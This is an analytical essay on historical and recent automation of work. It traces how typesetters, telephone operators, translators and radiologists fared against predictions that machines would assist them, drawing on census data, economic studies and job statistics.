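Bessen gives typesetters as an example of computers helping one occupation at another's expense. There are fewer typesetters now but more graphic designers, because designers with computers became more productive than typesetters. He also notes that there are fewer telephone operators but more receptionists. A prediction in 1985 that computers would help workers would have been correct for graphic designers and badly wrong for typesetters. Someone who made that prediction only about "jobs in publishing" could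 have claimed to be right despite the loss of typesetting jobs.

The growth in design jobs probably did little for most typesetters, because fast, accurate keyboard work is a different skill from judging how a page should look. Bessen also found that occupations that use computers heavily tend to employ a growing share of college graduates, which would have put Linotype operators who had trained as apprentices at a disadvantage.

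Some compositors held on for a long time. Detroit Typographical Union 18 still represented 130 of them at the city's two newspapers when it settled a dispute that had begun with a strike in 1995. According to the Communications Workers of America (CWA), which the typographers had joined by then, the newspapers had kept the compositors locked out since the strike ended in February 1997. The CWA suited the typographers because its telephone members had been arguing with employers about automation for decades.

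### From the switchboard to the dial

In a manual telephone exchange, every subscriber's line ended at a switchboard. The caller told an operator the number, and the operator joined the two lines by plugging a cord into a socket. A typical exchange served up to 10,000 subscribers, or about 50 million possible pairs, and a call across a large city went through more than one operator. Each new subscriber therefore made everyone else's calls a little harder to handle.

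Automatic telephone switches have existed since about 1890. When a caller turns the dial, electrical pulses travel down the line and move a series of switches in the exchange until the call reaches the right number. According to the Richmond Fed, one of the regional banks of the US Federal Reserve, the inventor Almon Strowger offered an early version to the Bell System, which decided against it and never replied. Bell's managers believed that human operators gave a flexible, intelligent service that automation could not match. They also disliked making customers do part of the work. For many years, Bell used automatic switches only as a stopgap in small places that couldn't yet justify an operator.

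The managers' preference delayed the change but did not last. Operators once made up more than half the workforce of AT&T, Bell's parent company. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021), the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross write that replacing them took nearly a century from the invention of mechanical switching. AT&T eventually automated mainly because its growing network had become too complicated to run by hand, not because operators had become hard to find.

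In 1917 AT&T's engineers began advising its local companies to install dial equipment in large cities. Internal projections were that it would reduce the number of operators there by up to 80 percent (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024, *Answering the Call of Automation*). This is an unusually clear claim of replacement, because an employer made it in advance and gave a number. The remaining operators would handle long-distance calls, information and emergencies, which needed more experience. The equipment would also create jobs for technicians, but these went mostly to men, while nearly all the operators were women.

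The company's engineers also predicted the speed of the change fairly well. The chief engineer, Bancroft Gherardi, expected more than half of Bell's telephones to be on dial by 1934, according to the Bell Laboratories Record (1929). The actual share was 32 percent in 1930 and 60 percent in 1940. At a steady rate, it would have passed 50 percent in 1936, but it may have done so sooner, since installation slowed late in the decade. Bell switched its last telephones to dial in 1978.

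### What officials said about operators

In March 1930 a British MP asked how many telephone staff had lost or would lose their jobs as automatic exchanges opened in London. The Postmaster-General, Hastings Lees-Smith, acknowledged that automatic exchanges needed fewer telephonists, but said the work was growing so much that "no reduction of telephone staff has taken place or is at present anticipated", according to Hansard (1930), the official record of Parliament. He was careful to acknowledge the fall in labour per call and to give a reason why jobs would hold up anyway. He also limited his forecast to what he anticipated "at present", which meant that almost nothing that happened later could prove him wrong.

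American figures from the same period show why such an answer would have been convincing.

| Telephone operators in the US | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the telephone industry | 73,000 | 135,000 | 182,000 | 153,000 |
| On private switchboards elsewhere | 2,400 | 5,700 | 22,800 | 41,200 |

According to census counts from Feigenbaum and Gross, the telephone industry added 47,000 operators during the 1920s, even as Bell moved nearly a third of its telephones to dial. The total number of operators, including those at switchboards run by hotels, hospitals and large firms, was 38 percent higher in 1940 than in 1920. Someone who promised in 1920 that dial telephones would leave operators' jobs intact could have cited these totals for twenty years.

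But opportunities for young women fell sharply, which the totals don't show. White, American-born women aged 16 to 25 held about 108,000 of the telephone industry's operator jobs in 1930 and only about 42,000 in 1940. The number held by everyone else rose from roughly 74,000 to 110,000. The industry was losing beginners and keeping more of its experienced staff, as one would expect if companies cut hiring and gave the remaining, harder work to older women. The Depression must have contributed too.

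By 1955, people were citing the telephone industry as a success story, much as they later cited bank tellers. Joseph Beirne, president of the CWA, complained to a congressional committee that the industry had become a popular example of automation increasing employment "all by itself". He said he welcomed new technology, but argued that it would displace workers unless telephone use rose by "literally fabulous" amounts, and he doubted that the growth of the previous decade would continue. Clifton Phalen, president of Michigan Bell, replied in effect that new services would provide the growth, and promised that new technology would come "with ample time for adjustment and retraining of workers". Lightwave's *Unemployment and fear of fiber* quotes both men at length.

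Beirne's arithmetic was sound. If a machine removes 80 percent of the labour in each call, the number of calls has to rise fivefold to keep employment level. But a fivefold increase is enough only if every additional call needs some of an operator's time, and a local call on a dial telephone needs none. Once a city had converted, only growth in long-distance and other assisted calls could create more work for operators. Weavers and tellers, by contrast, were still needed for some of the work that each additional yard of cloth or new branch required.

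Lightwave's columnist concludes that Beirne was more accurate than Phalen, because 500,000 telecommunications workers had recently lost their jobs when the column appeared in the early 2000s. These losses are weak evidence, because they came almost half a century after the hearing and followed a glut of network capacity and the bankruptcy of WorldCom. They provide little information about operators or retraining. Phalen's promise about time is also hard to fault for the system as a whole, which Bell took about sixty years to convert, although what mattered to an individual operator was when her own exchange changed over.

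The Labour MP Ness Edwards was blunter in 1959. Responding to government plans for the telephone service, he said he couldn't see how operators would be more helpful in an automatic system "because they will not be there" (Hansard, 1959). He exaggerated a little, because someone still has to answer emergency calls, but his remark predicted the occupation's long-term future better than Lees-Smith's answer had.

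### What happened to the operators

Feigenbaum and Gross could measure the effect of dial telephones unusually well because telephone companies converted one city at a time. After two or three years of preparation, the switch took a few minutes. Similar towns often switched at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in December 1924, but Lowell, a manufacturing town ten miles away, did not get them until March 1939.

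Feigenbaum and Gross collected these dates from AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They concentrated on about 2,800 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because companies usually converted such places all at once. By 1940, 261 of these cities had switched. The economists compared changes in cities that had converted with changes in cities that had not. After a conversion, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. They found similar effects in big cities using a different method. AT&T's engineers had made their projection for big cities, so it seems to have been about right.

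To find out what became of the operators themselves, Feigenbaum and Gross had to follow individual women from one census to the next, which was difficult because most women changed their surnames when they married. They used family trees that amateur genealogists had built online to trace 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and another 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. They compared operators in cities that converted with operators in cities that did not, and also with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods. The women in family trees are not a random sample, so the researchers weighted the results to correct for this.

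Operators whose city converted to dial service were about 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone company operators ten years later. Only about a quarter would have stayed that long anyway, so conversion reduced the number who stayed by roughly a third. Women over 25 did worst. They were about 7 points less likely to be working at all, which accounts for more than half of the jobs this age group lost. Women who kept working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, and the typical pay of their occupations was about 5 percent lower than it would have been without the change. The pay figures are approximate because the census did not collect income data until 1940, so they are based on the median for each occupation.

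Employers and newspapers had offered several reasons to think that operators would be all right, and the study makes it possible to check them.

Telephone companies found other positions for some operators, but conversion raised the chance of having a different job in the telephone industry by only about 1 percentage point, which would cover around one in eight of those displaced. Results were somewhat better in a smaller survey by the US Women's Bureau. Of 78 operators who lost their jobs in two cities, 18 were working for the telephone company again a year later, some in other towns, and 33 had found work in other industries. The other 27, just over a third, apparently had no job. Many of those who found work had been unemployed for a time and earned less than before. The companies had asked local businesses to help find jobs for the women.

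Private switchboards were another possible source of work, and the number of operators on them rose sevenfold between 1920 and 1940. Seven of the 78 women in the survey took such jobs. But in the larger study, conversion made no clear difference to the chance that a former telephone company operator would be working on a private switchboard ten years later. Most of the new positions must have gone to other people.

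Newspaper reports on conversions to dial sometimes mentioned marriage as an answer for displaced operators. Most young single women in the study did marry within ten years, whether or not their city had dial telephones, and conversion had no discernible effect on marriage among the younger operators. There is weak evidence that conversion made older single operators more likely to marry. Marriage offered little to women who had planned to keep working.

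High turnover must also have made the change look painless. AT&T memos recorded that up to 40 percent of operators left each year. At that rate, a company that stopped hiring would lose 78 percent of its operators in three years (1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78). That is almost exactly the reduction AT&T's engineers had projected, and three years is about how long it took to prepare an exchange. In theory, attrition could have achieved nearly all of the reduction, but the switchboard needed its full staff until the minute of the changeover. The women who lost the most were those who had stayed longest, who were also the least likely to leave on their own.

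### The women who would have become operators

Young women entering the labour market did better. In the average converted city, the share of young white, American-born women who worked as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with a job of any kind hardly changed, with an estimated rise of 0.03 points. They also didn't stay in school longer or marry earlier. More of them became typists and secretaries, whose pay was similar, or took lower-paid work in restaurants and other food services.

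This is the most encouraging result in the study, but it is somewhat uncertain. Feigenbaum and Gross could rule out a fall in employment as big as the loss of operator jobs only at slightly above the 10 percent significance level, which is weaker than researchers usually want. Their wage data are also limited, though they found no sign that young women's pay fell significantly.

Feigenbaum and Gross checked whether the replacement jobs arose because dial service made local businesses more productive, and concluded that such effects were small. Most of the new secretarial jobs appeared in industries that had not previously employed secretaries. Their preferred explanation is that employers found new uses for young women once telephone companies hired fewer of them. This is plausible, but it required other employers to want workers. The loss of operator jobs did more harm in cities dominated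 by manufacturing and in places where the Depression had weakened demand.

### Scoring the two cases

The five outcomes separate rather differently in the two occupations.

| Outcome | Typesetters | Telephone operators |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Moved to a keyboard with the Linotype; computers and designers later took over most of them | Customers dialled local calls; operators kept long-distance, information and emergency calls |
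| Labour per unit of output | Fell with the Linotype, and again when nobody had to retype copy | Fell to nothing for a local dial call |
| Employment | Survived the Linotype by about ninety years, then collapsed | Rose nationally until about 1930, but fell at once in converted cities |
| Incumbents | Kept their jobs where they had a guarantee like New York's | Were less likely to be working ten years later, especially if over 25 |
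| Pay | Unclear | Former operators moved into occupations that paid about 5 percent less |

A claim that automation would help typesetters rather than replace them would have been correct for the Linotype but not for the computer. The same claim about telephone operators would have been wrong in each city as soon as dial service arrived, although the national number of operators made it look right for much longer.

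The row on incumbents is surprising because a New York printer in 1978 was much safer than an operator facing replacement in 1925, even though the printer's occupation was about to disappear and the operator's was still growing quickly across the country. Bargaining power probably explains much of the difference. Big Six could block the machines until publishers paid for the right to use them. The operators had no comparable right to sell, because company unions had replaced their independent unions in the early 1920s, just as the conversions were getting under way.

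## Were translators right that machine translation would remain a tool?

Translators have had much longer to prepare for machine translation than typesetters or telephone operators had to prepare for the machines that affected their work. In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM used a computer to translate simple, carefully chosen sentences. Since the 1960s, people who knew the work well have argued that computers would do better as aids to translators than as substitutes for them. In the United States, translators' optimism has so far been roughly right about the number of jobs, though that number has recently begun to fall. It looks much less accurate about pay.

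### The committee that preferred glossaries

In the decade before 1966, the US government spent about $20 million on machine translation and related research, largely in the hope of reading Soviet science. The agencies funding this work asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the Academy appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

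The committee defined machine translation strictly, as a computer turning a text into useful English without any human editing, and nobody had managed this with general scientific writing. After eight years, the Georgetown researchers still needed people to correct the output, and the result took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. Uncorrected output was painful to read. Some systems printed several meanings for an ambiguous word, so a list of plants in an article on space biology included "onion/bow" (the Russian word means both). People who read physics papers in raw machine translation were 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower.

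ALPAC's members preferred a smaller role for the computer, helping translators with terminology. At the West German armed forces' translation agency in Mannheim, translators underlined the technical terms they wanted help with, and a computer printed a glossary of those terms in the order they appeared. In a small trial, translators with ordinary dictionaries took 66 percent longer on average than translators with the glossary, who also made a third fewer errors. The European Coal and Steel Community in Luxembourg, a forerunner of the European Union, had a similar system. The head of its terminology office estimated that translators spent at least a quarter of their time on terminology.

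None of this was a promise about jobs. ALPAC thought the country already had too many translators. About 500 were looking for work through the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. The committee was puzzled that anyone would spend so much to mechanise a "small and already economically depressed industry", and translators' low pay was part of its case against machine translation. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per thousand Russian words, while a government service that hired freelancers charged $16 per thousand words of English. The committee thought a sudden breakthrough very unlikely but did not rule one out, and it quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical.

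The computational linguist Martin Kay wrote that nobody acted on the committee's positive recommendations (Kay, 1973). He later made a similar proposal at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. In *The proper place of men and machines in language translation*, Kay (1980) argued that full machine translation "stands no chance of filling actual needs for translation", which were growing quickly. He thought it would be better to build a "translator's amanuensis", a word processor with some simple functions for translators. But he also thought that gradual improvements to this assistant could eventually lead to full machine translation, in which case the human translator's place would no longer be secure.

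Both forecasts held up for a long time. Kay returned to the subject in 1997 in an article called *It's still the proper place*. When Google Translate appeared in 2006, 40 years after ALPAC's report and 26 years after Kay's paper, few people would have trusted it to translate a contract.

### How the machines improved

Early systems relied on dictionaries and rules that linguists wrote by hand. Statistical systems came next and used large collections of existing translations to work out which words and phrases usually corresponded. Neural systems, which began to spread in 2016, also learn from existing translations, but they take account of the whole sentence and produce much more fluent output. Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* recounts that in 2017 Google introduced a neural design for translation called the transformer, on which OpenAI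 later built ChatGPT. Large language models such as ChatGPT learn from text of all kinds. They can translate without a specialized system, and users can tell them what tone or terminology to use.

The statistical and neural systems therefore learned from translators' own work. In its *FIT Position Paper on Machine Translation*, the International Federation of Translators (FIT), the profession's worldwide umbrella body, called on associations to protect translators' copyright in the translations that developers used.

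### What the associations said

Translators' associations have mostly made claims about quality. In 2010 Nicholas Hartmann, president of the American Translators Association (ATA), spoke to machine translation specialists on behalf of its 11,000 members. In *Real voices* (Hartmann, 2010), he described human translation as conveying "authentic voices based on much more than words". The *ATA Position Paper* (2018) called machine translation "one of several valuable tools" for producing professional work. According to the paper, translators had first laughed at the technology and then felt threatened by it, but most had accepted it by 2018.

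Even if claims like these are true, translators can lose income, because a client may agree that a human would do better and still buy the cheaper translation.

The International Federation of Translators (FIT) came closer to a forecast about jobs. According to Cornelius (2016), its position was that there would be "enough work for translators who do not feel threatened by MT". FIT gave no date or number, and the condition makes the claim almost impossible to refute, since one can always say that a translator who ran out of work had felt threatened. The *FIT Position Paper on the Future for Professional Translators*, published in a journal in 2017, was more guarded. In it, FIT said the profession's future depended on whether translators could turn the threat into an opportunity, mainly by specialising and advising clients. That is sensible advice, but very little of it is a prediction. FIT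 also urged associations to speak out against the "commoditisation of translation", so it expected pressure on prices.

Outsiders often made bolder claims. In April 2023 an economist at the labour-market data company Lightcast said in its article *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* that "translators aren't being replaced by AI". Lightcast's evidence was *Not lost in translation*, a study for the OECD of online job advertisements for language professionals in ten countries. But the advertisements dated from 2015 to 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and would have missed most freelance work.

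By 2025 the ATA's president, Geoff Koby, was less reassuring. He called the technology a "double-edged sword" and said translators might be "shoehorned exclusively into the role of post-editors", according to Kent State University's *Artificial Intelligence in Translation and Interpretation* (2025). Post-editing means correcting a machine's translation instead of translating from scratch. Machine translation would still be a tool in that case, but translators might have little say in how to use it.

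The Bureau of Labor Statistics has also become more cautious. In the edition with 2010 figures of its handbook entry *Interpreters and Translators*, it wrote that these jobs "cannot be entirely automated" because computers could not yet match human work. In the current edition, it limits this claim to "many" of the jobs and says that computers fall short "in most cases".

### Jobs and pay

Bureau of Labor Statistics counts of interpreters and translators begin at 22,000 in 2000, according to *A Look at Data on Changes in our Profession* (2021) in The NAJIT Observer, a blog for court interpreters. The later counts below come from the Bureau's handbook, some of them through that blog, the trade publication Slator, Truity's *Interpreter or Translator* and O*NET OnLine's *Colorado Employment Trends*.

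| Year | Interpreters and translators in the US | Projection made from that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 58,400 | 83,000 by 2020 |
| 2016 | 68,200 | 80,300 by 2026 |
| 2019 | 77,400 | about 92,900 by 2029 |
| 2021 | 69,400 | |
| 2023 | 78,300 | |
| 2024 | 75,300 | 76,600 by 2034 |
| 2025 | 73,900 | 75,400 by 2035 |

The number of jobs rose by 27 percent between 2010 and 2025, while total American employment grew by about a fifth. Anyone who predicted in 2010 that machine translation would leave the occupation intact can cite this growth. Michigan Public (2024) reported that "the great AI massacre of translator jobs has not arrived", and the Bureau's figures support this, since its 2023 count is the highest in the table.

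Since 2023, however, the occupation has lost 4,400 jobs, or nearly 6 percent. The loss seems to have fallen almost entirely on freelancers. Self-employed people went from 32 percent of the total in 2023 to 28 percent in 2025, or from about 25,000 to 21,000, while the number of employees stayed at roughly 53,000. Some of this change may be noise, since the self-employed share has swung widely and was only 21 percent in 2019. Still, freelancers would probably feel a fall in demand first, because a client can stop sending them work without dismissing anybody.

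A more serious limitation is that the Bureau does not count translators and interpreters separately. Interpreters work with speech or sign language, often in hospitals, courts and schools, and Google Translate could not replace most of them during the 2010s. If their numbers grew strongly, the number of translators may have stopped growing or fallen well before 2023 without the total showing it.

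Interpreters' and translators' pay has fallen relative to pay in other occupations. In 2010 the median employed interpreter or translator earned $43,300, 28 percent more than the median for all occupations. In 2025 the median was $60,170, 18 percent more than for all occupations. Most of the recent lag dates from after 2019. Wagedex, a website that compiles the Bureau's data, calculates that the occupation's median pay rose 16.1 percent between 2019 and 2025, compared with 24.5 percent for the typical occupation. Consumer prices rose by about a quarter over the same period, so the median pay bought less in 2025 than in 2019. The statistics exclude the self-employed, who probably did worse.

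The number of bookkeepers fell and their pay rose when computers took over part of their work. The number of interpreters and translators has grown since 2010, but their pay has fallen behind, which is closer to what happened to inventory clerks. Autor and Thompson would probably conclude that machine translation had taken over some of the expert work. But a shift from translating to interpreting jobs could also have affected median pay.

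### Translators and Google Translate, city by city

There are more translator jobs than in 2010, but there may be fewer than there would have been without machine translation. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in translation*, tried to estimate the difference by comparing parts of the United States where people took up Google Translate quickly after its mobile app came out in 2010 with parts where they took it up more slowly. They used regional interest in the service as their measure of use. Translator employment did worse where use grew more.

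Places that use Google Translate heavily may differ from others in ways that also affect translators' jobs. In the academic paper, which covers 695 local labour markets, Llanos-Paredes and Frey address this with an instrumental variable, a factor that influences how much people use Google Translate but should not affect translators' jobs by any other route. They also run placebo tests, checking for the same pattern where machine translation should have had no effect. Both methods supported the result. As machine translation improved, demand also fell for skills in all the foreign languages they investigated: Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German.

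A slight increase in the use of Google Translate was associated with a 0.71 percent drop in translators' job growth, according to Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025). In an essay for Convoco, the two economists estimate that about 28,000 more translator jobs would otherwise have emerged between 2010 and 2023.

The economists' estimate is large for such a small occupation. If they counted jobs as the Bureau does, there would have been about 106,000 interpreters and translators in 2023 without machine translation, instead of 78,300. That would mean growth of 82 percent in thirteen years. The Bureau's projection from 2010 was for 42 percent growth in ten years, which was considered very optimistic. Extending it at the same pace to 2023 gives only 92,000 jobs, which implies a shortfall of about 14,000, half the economists' estimate. The true shortfall could be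 within this range or outside it, but both calculations suggest that the occupation grew less than it would have without machine translation.

wxrks' *Is Google Translate replacing translators*, a blog post from a company in the translation business, objects that ordinary people search for Google Translate to read a web page, whereas most paid translation goes to large companies with long-term suppliers. This is a fair criticism of the measure. Translators also deliver their work electronically, so a translator in Ohio may lose a client in California. But errors of this kind would normally make an effect harder to detect, and the economists found one anyway. It may be that their method mostly picks up local work, such as translating for small businesses and immigrants, and tells us less about big corporate contracts.

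### Why post-editing keeps people busy for less money

A translator starting from scratch reads a sentence, works out what it means and writes it in the other language. A post-editor compares a machine-translated sentence with the original, decides whether it is right and repairs it if necessary. Better machines leave less to repair, but the remaining errors can be harder to spot than an obvious failure like "onion/bow". Experts warn that the more natural a translation sounds, the harder it is to find the errors that matter, according to *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish article on the trillion words a month that Google Translate now handles.

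Translators usually charge by the word, and post-editing pays less per word. In 1966, ALPAC reported an experiment it had arranged in which post-editing took as long as translating. To the committee's surprise, people were still willing to do it for less, perhaps because correcting a text feels easier than writing one, or because translators had few better offers.

More recently, machine translation with human post-editing has cost clients about 40 percent less than conventional human translation, so they have had more documents translated, according to Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*. Translators earn less per word but translate more words per hour, so whether they gain or lose depends on which change is larger.

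Suppose a translator's rate also falls by 40 percent. To earn as much per hour as before, the translator has to work 67 percent faster (1/0.6 ≈ 1.67). If post-editing makes the work only 30 percent faster, hourly earnings fall by 22 percent (0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78). But the total volume of work has to rise by only 30 percent to keep every translator fully occupied. With an elasticity of demand of 0.5, a 40 percent price cut would raise volume by almost that much.

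In Bessen's simple model, the same elasticity and price cut eliminated nearly a quarter of the jobs, because wages were fixed and the whole price cut had to come from saved labour. Here, part of the cut comes out of translators' earnings, so their number can hold steady and employment statistics will show very little of the harm.

Freelancing makes this more likely. A bank that needs fewer tellers has to cut jobs or leave vacancies open, but a translation agency can offer a lower rate or send fewer documents. Someone who gets half as much work as before may still count as a working translator.

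*AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), an article about four translators on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that high-end written work paid 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters in 2017, whereas 150 to 200 yuan or less is now common. At the midpoints of those ranges, a translator would have to work about 2.4 times as fast to earn the same. This comparison exaggerates the fall somewhat, because the older rate was for premium work. Agencies have cut rates repeatedly since 2024, stopped paying for repeated words, and moved much of their work to human correction of machine drafts, which pays less but isn't much quicker. Four translators are too few to represent the profession, but their experience is consistent with the arithmetic.

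National figures for China point the same way. 樊 (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, describes a talk in which Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing, discussed the Chinese industry's 2026 report. About 6.87 million people in China work in translation, and the number is growing by 0.9 percent a year, but the value of the industry's output fell in 2025. Peng warned against too much pessimism because the statistics leave out technology companies that sell AI translation. This is little comfort to translators, since those companies' revenue may be what translators have lost.

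Surveys don't settle what has happened to freelancers' incomes either. Over 75 percent of translators in a 2024 survey feared that generative AI would reduce their income, according to Convoco. This measures what translators expected, and some may have been too pessimistic. The most worried may also be the most willing to answer. On the other hand, a survey of working translators misses anyone who has already left the profession, so it can understate the damage.

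### The work that is left

The best argument for the profession's optimism is that people want far more translation than they used to, and Kay was right that demand was growing quickly. But machines have done most of the additional translation. Translators at one Washington agency in the 1960s produced about 2,400 words a day. At that speed, translating the trillion words that pass through Google Translate each month would take about 20 million people. Almost nobody would have paid for most of this translation, so it doesn't represent 20 million lost jobs, but it doesn't create many jobs either. Someone reading a web page in raw machine translation needs no translator, just as a local call on a dial telephone needed no operator. Only post-edited documents take some of a translator's time, as new bank branches needed some tellers.

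In China, companies now deliver nearly 30 percent of translation tasks without human involvement and about 40 percent with people editing the machine's output, according to Peng. If the fully automatic share keeps rising, cheaper translation will help translators less and less, however much the volume grows.

Revenue figures provide little evidence of a boom. According to Convoco, the American translation industry's revenue grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, an increase of about 10 percent, which was less than inflation.

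Some kinds of work have held up better. Slow Boring reported in 2023 that clients in law and medicine would still pay extra for human quality because mistakes can be very expensive. In literature, Peng said that no reputable Chinese publisher would print an unedited machine translation, although publishers could still print an edited one and pay the translator less. The Bureau expects demand for American Sign Language interpreters to grow as more people use video relay services. Anna, one of the four translators in the article on 虎嗅网, now concentrates on medical interpreting and charges some clients 8,000 yuan a day, compared with 3,500 in 2017.

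Spoken work is not entirely safe, though. Live AI subtitles have replaced Chinese interpreters at many small and medium-sized events, and the interpreters' orders have fallen by at least 20 percent, according to 虎嗅网. In 2018 a simultaneous interpreter wrote an article for the World Economic Forum about why machines would not take over the job, but its title, *AI won't replace human translators yet*, sensibly left open the possibility that they eventually would.

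When dial telephones arrived, young women found other work while experienced operators suffered. In Chinese translation, beginners seem to have more to fear, because established translators have specialisms and their own clients, while machines now translate the cheap, ordinary texts that newcomers used to learn from. Clients want translators with years of experience, and there are fewer ways to get it. The Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California, one of the world's best-known translation schools, plans to end its in-person graduate programmes in the summer of 2027, and many people blame AI. If fewer people train, the number of translators could fall for years through attrition alone, even if translators with good clients keep them until they retire.

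## Were radiologists right that AI would assist them?

Radiologists are physicians who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. In 2016 their work looked at least as easy to automate as translation. The images were already digital, the same questions came up every day, and a biopsy or later scan could often confirm the answer. One of the best-known researchers in AI said it was time to stop training radiologists. Radiologists replied that AI would help them, and ten years later there are more of them and they earn more. They were right about their jobs, but several of their reasons were poor, and American hospitals have not yet let AI do enough of the work to test the claim properly.

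### Two predictions

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind modern image recognition, would do better than radiologists within five years. He said it might take ten and that there were already plenty of radiologists. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage objected. A comment in an online discussion, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, restated the forecast as a testable claim that by November 2026, a date that has now passed, deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely, except where regulations require a physician.

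Gans separates Hinton's forecast from his advice. Hinton was an expert on whether computers would learn to diagnose from images, but the decision to stop training radiologists also depended on how many scans doctors would order, what else radiologists did, and who could legally sign a report.

If the country had followed Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, people already in residency, which takes five or six years, would have kept qualifying until about 2021. If radiologists practise for 35 years on average, the next five years without newcomers would have left the country with about 14 percent fewer of them by 2026. A physician who wrote about the forecast in The New Republic was in college when Hinton made it and in the second year of residency when he won the Nobel Prize in 2024.

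The profession's best-known reply came from Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) on 27 November 2017. He put the question of whether AI would ever replace radiologists on a slide and answered no, "but radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't", according to Stanford AIMI's *RSNA 2017* (2017). A year later the chair of the American College of Radiology (ACR), the profession's main American body, used almost the same sentence on a slide (McGinty, 2018, in *Fostering a Strong Ecosystem for AI in Medical Imaging*). Leaders of the College's data science institute were a little less sure, writing that radiologists might be "marginalized by AI" if they did nothing, according to HealthExec's *AI won't replace radiologists, but it should make them better physicians*.

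Langlotz's "no" has no time limit, so it could still prove wrong. In the second half of his sentence, he predicts that some radiologists will be replaced. He doesn't specify how many the country will need. If AI let its users read scans twice as fast, they could take over everyone else's work, and his sentence would be true even if the profession shrank by half.

Hinton has since revised his view twice. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. His claim to have meant only image analysis is hard to reconcile with his remarks about training, which were career advice. He was franker in June 2026, calling his forecast a "bad prediction" in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would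 Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He said he had not foreseen that cheaper reading would lead doctors to order more scans. His idea of a radiologist had also come from a former student who only read scans and never talked to people. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but no longer claims to know whether there will be more radiologists or fewer.

### Jobs, pay and workload

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent in ten years, according to an economist interviewed in Fortune (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). Total American employment grew at a similar rate, so radiologists have roughly kept their share of jobs. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives a figure of $520,000, probably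 for 2024, and puts the increase since 2015 at 48 percent. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that period.

Employers want more radiologists than they can find. Residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4 percent more than in 2024. In May 2026 a recruiting platform counted 7,469 open positions, a fifth of them open for more than 60 days. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of radiologists will grow by 5 percent between 2024 and 2034.

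Judged by radiologists' jobs and pay, the claim that AI would complement their work therefore looks right after ten years. But by one estimate only 48 percent of radiologists were using AI in 2024, and in a 2025 survey just 19 percent of those trying or deploying it reported a high degree of success. Most of the growth in bank tellers' jobs came before cash machines could have had much effect on them, and AI may likewise have had little effect so far on radiologists' jobs and pay.

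The low rate of use also counts against Langlotz's prediction that radiologists who use AI would replace those who don't. About half of radiologists were working without AI in 2024, and with so many vacancies, there is no sign that they were losing their jobs to colleagues who used it.

The work hasn't obviously become more pleasant, either. Langlotz predicted in 2017 that AI would "make our lives better and easier". Caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, and Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist, told Fortune that his colleagues were getting "really, really burnt out" as they read more studies for less money per study. Chang has an interest in describing the problem this way, because his company sells software that drafts the conclusions of reports, which he says saves close to an hour per shift. AI didn't cause the extra work, but it hasn't saved enough time to make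 up for it.

### More scans

Hinton's first explanation for his mistake is rising demand, which is also Bessen's explanation for weavers. The use of imaging also rose when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists became 27 percent more productive at reading plain X-rays and 98 percent more productive at reading CT scans within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs, according to Works in Progress. Between 2000 and 2008, the use of imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 percent.

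It is less clear that price explains the increase. The radiologist's fee is only part of the cost of a scan. Suppose it is a fifth, and AI halves the time needed to read each scan. Even if the buyer got the whole saving, the price would fall by only 10 percent, but doctors would have to order twice as many scans to keep radiologists equally busy. That would require a price elasticity of demand of about 6.6, which is implausibly high.

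Waiting time probably affects how many scans doctors order more than price does. After hospitals switched to digital images, the median wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 for patients discharged from emergency departments. Doctors began ordering whole-body CT scans, once reserved for exceptional cases, for many injured patients. AI that reads scans within minutes might encourage even more scanning in the same way.

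Over the past decade, though, demand has also grown because Americans are older and more of them have health insurance. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that AI has made imaging cheaper and faster. That may be true, but radiologists used AI too little for that to explain most of the growth. Rising demand is probably the best explanation for why radiologists are doing well, and it would have helped them even without deep learning.

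### The rest of the job

Hinton's second explanation, that radiologists do much more than read scans, is popular among technology executives as well as radiologists. The evidence for it is mixed. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. But a reader of the Works in Progress article pointed out that the rest included teaching, meals, and hands-on procedures that many radiologists don't perform.

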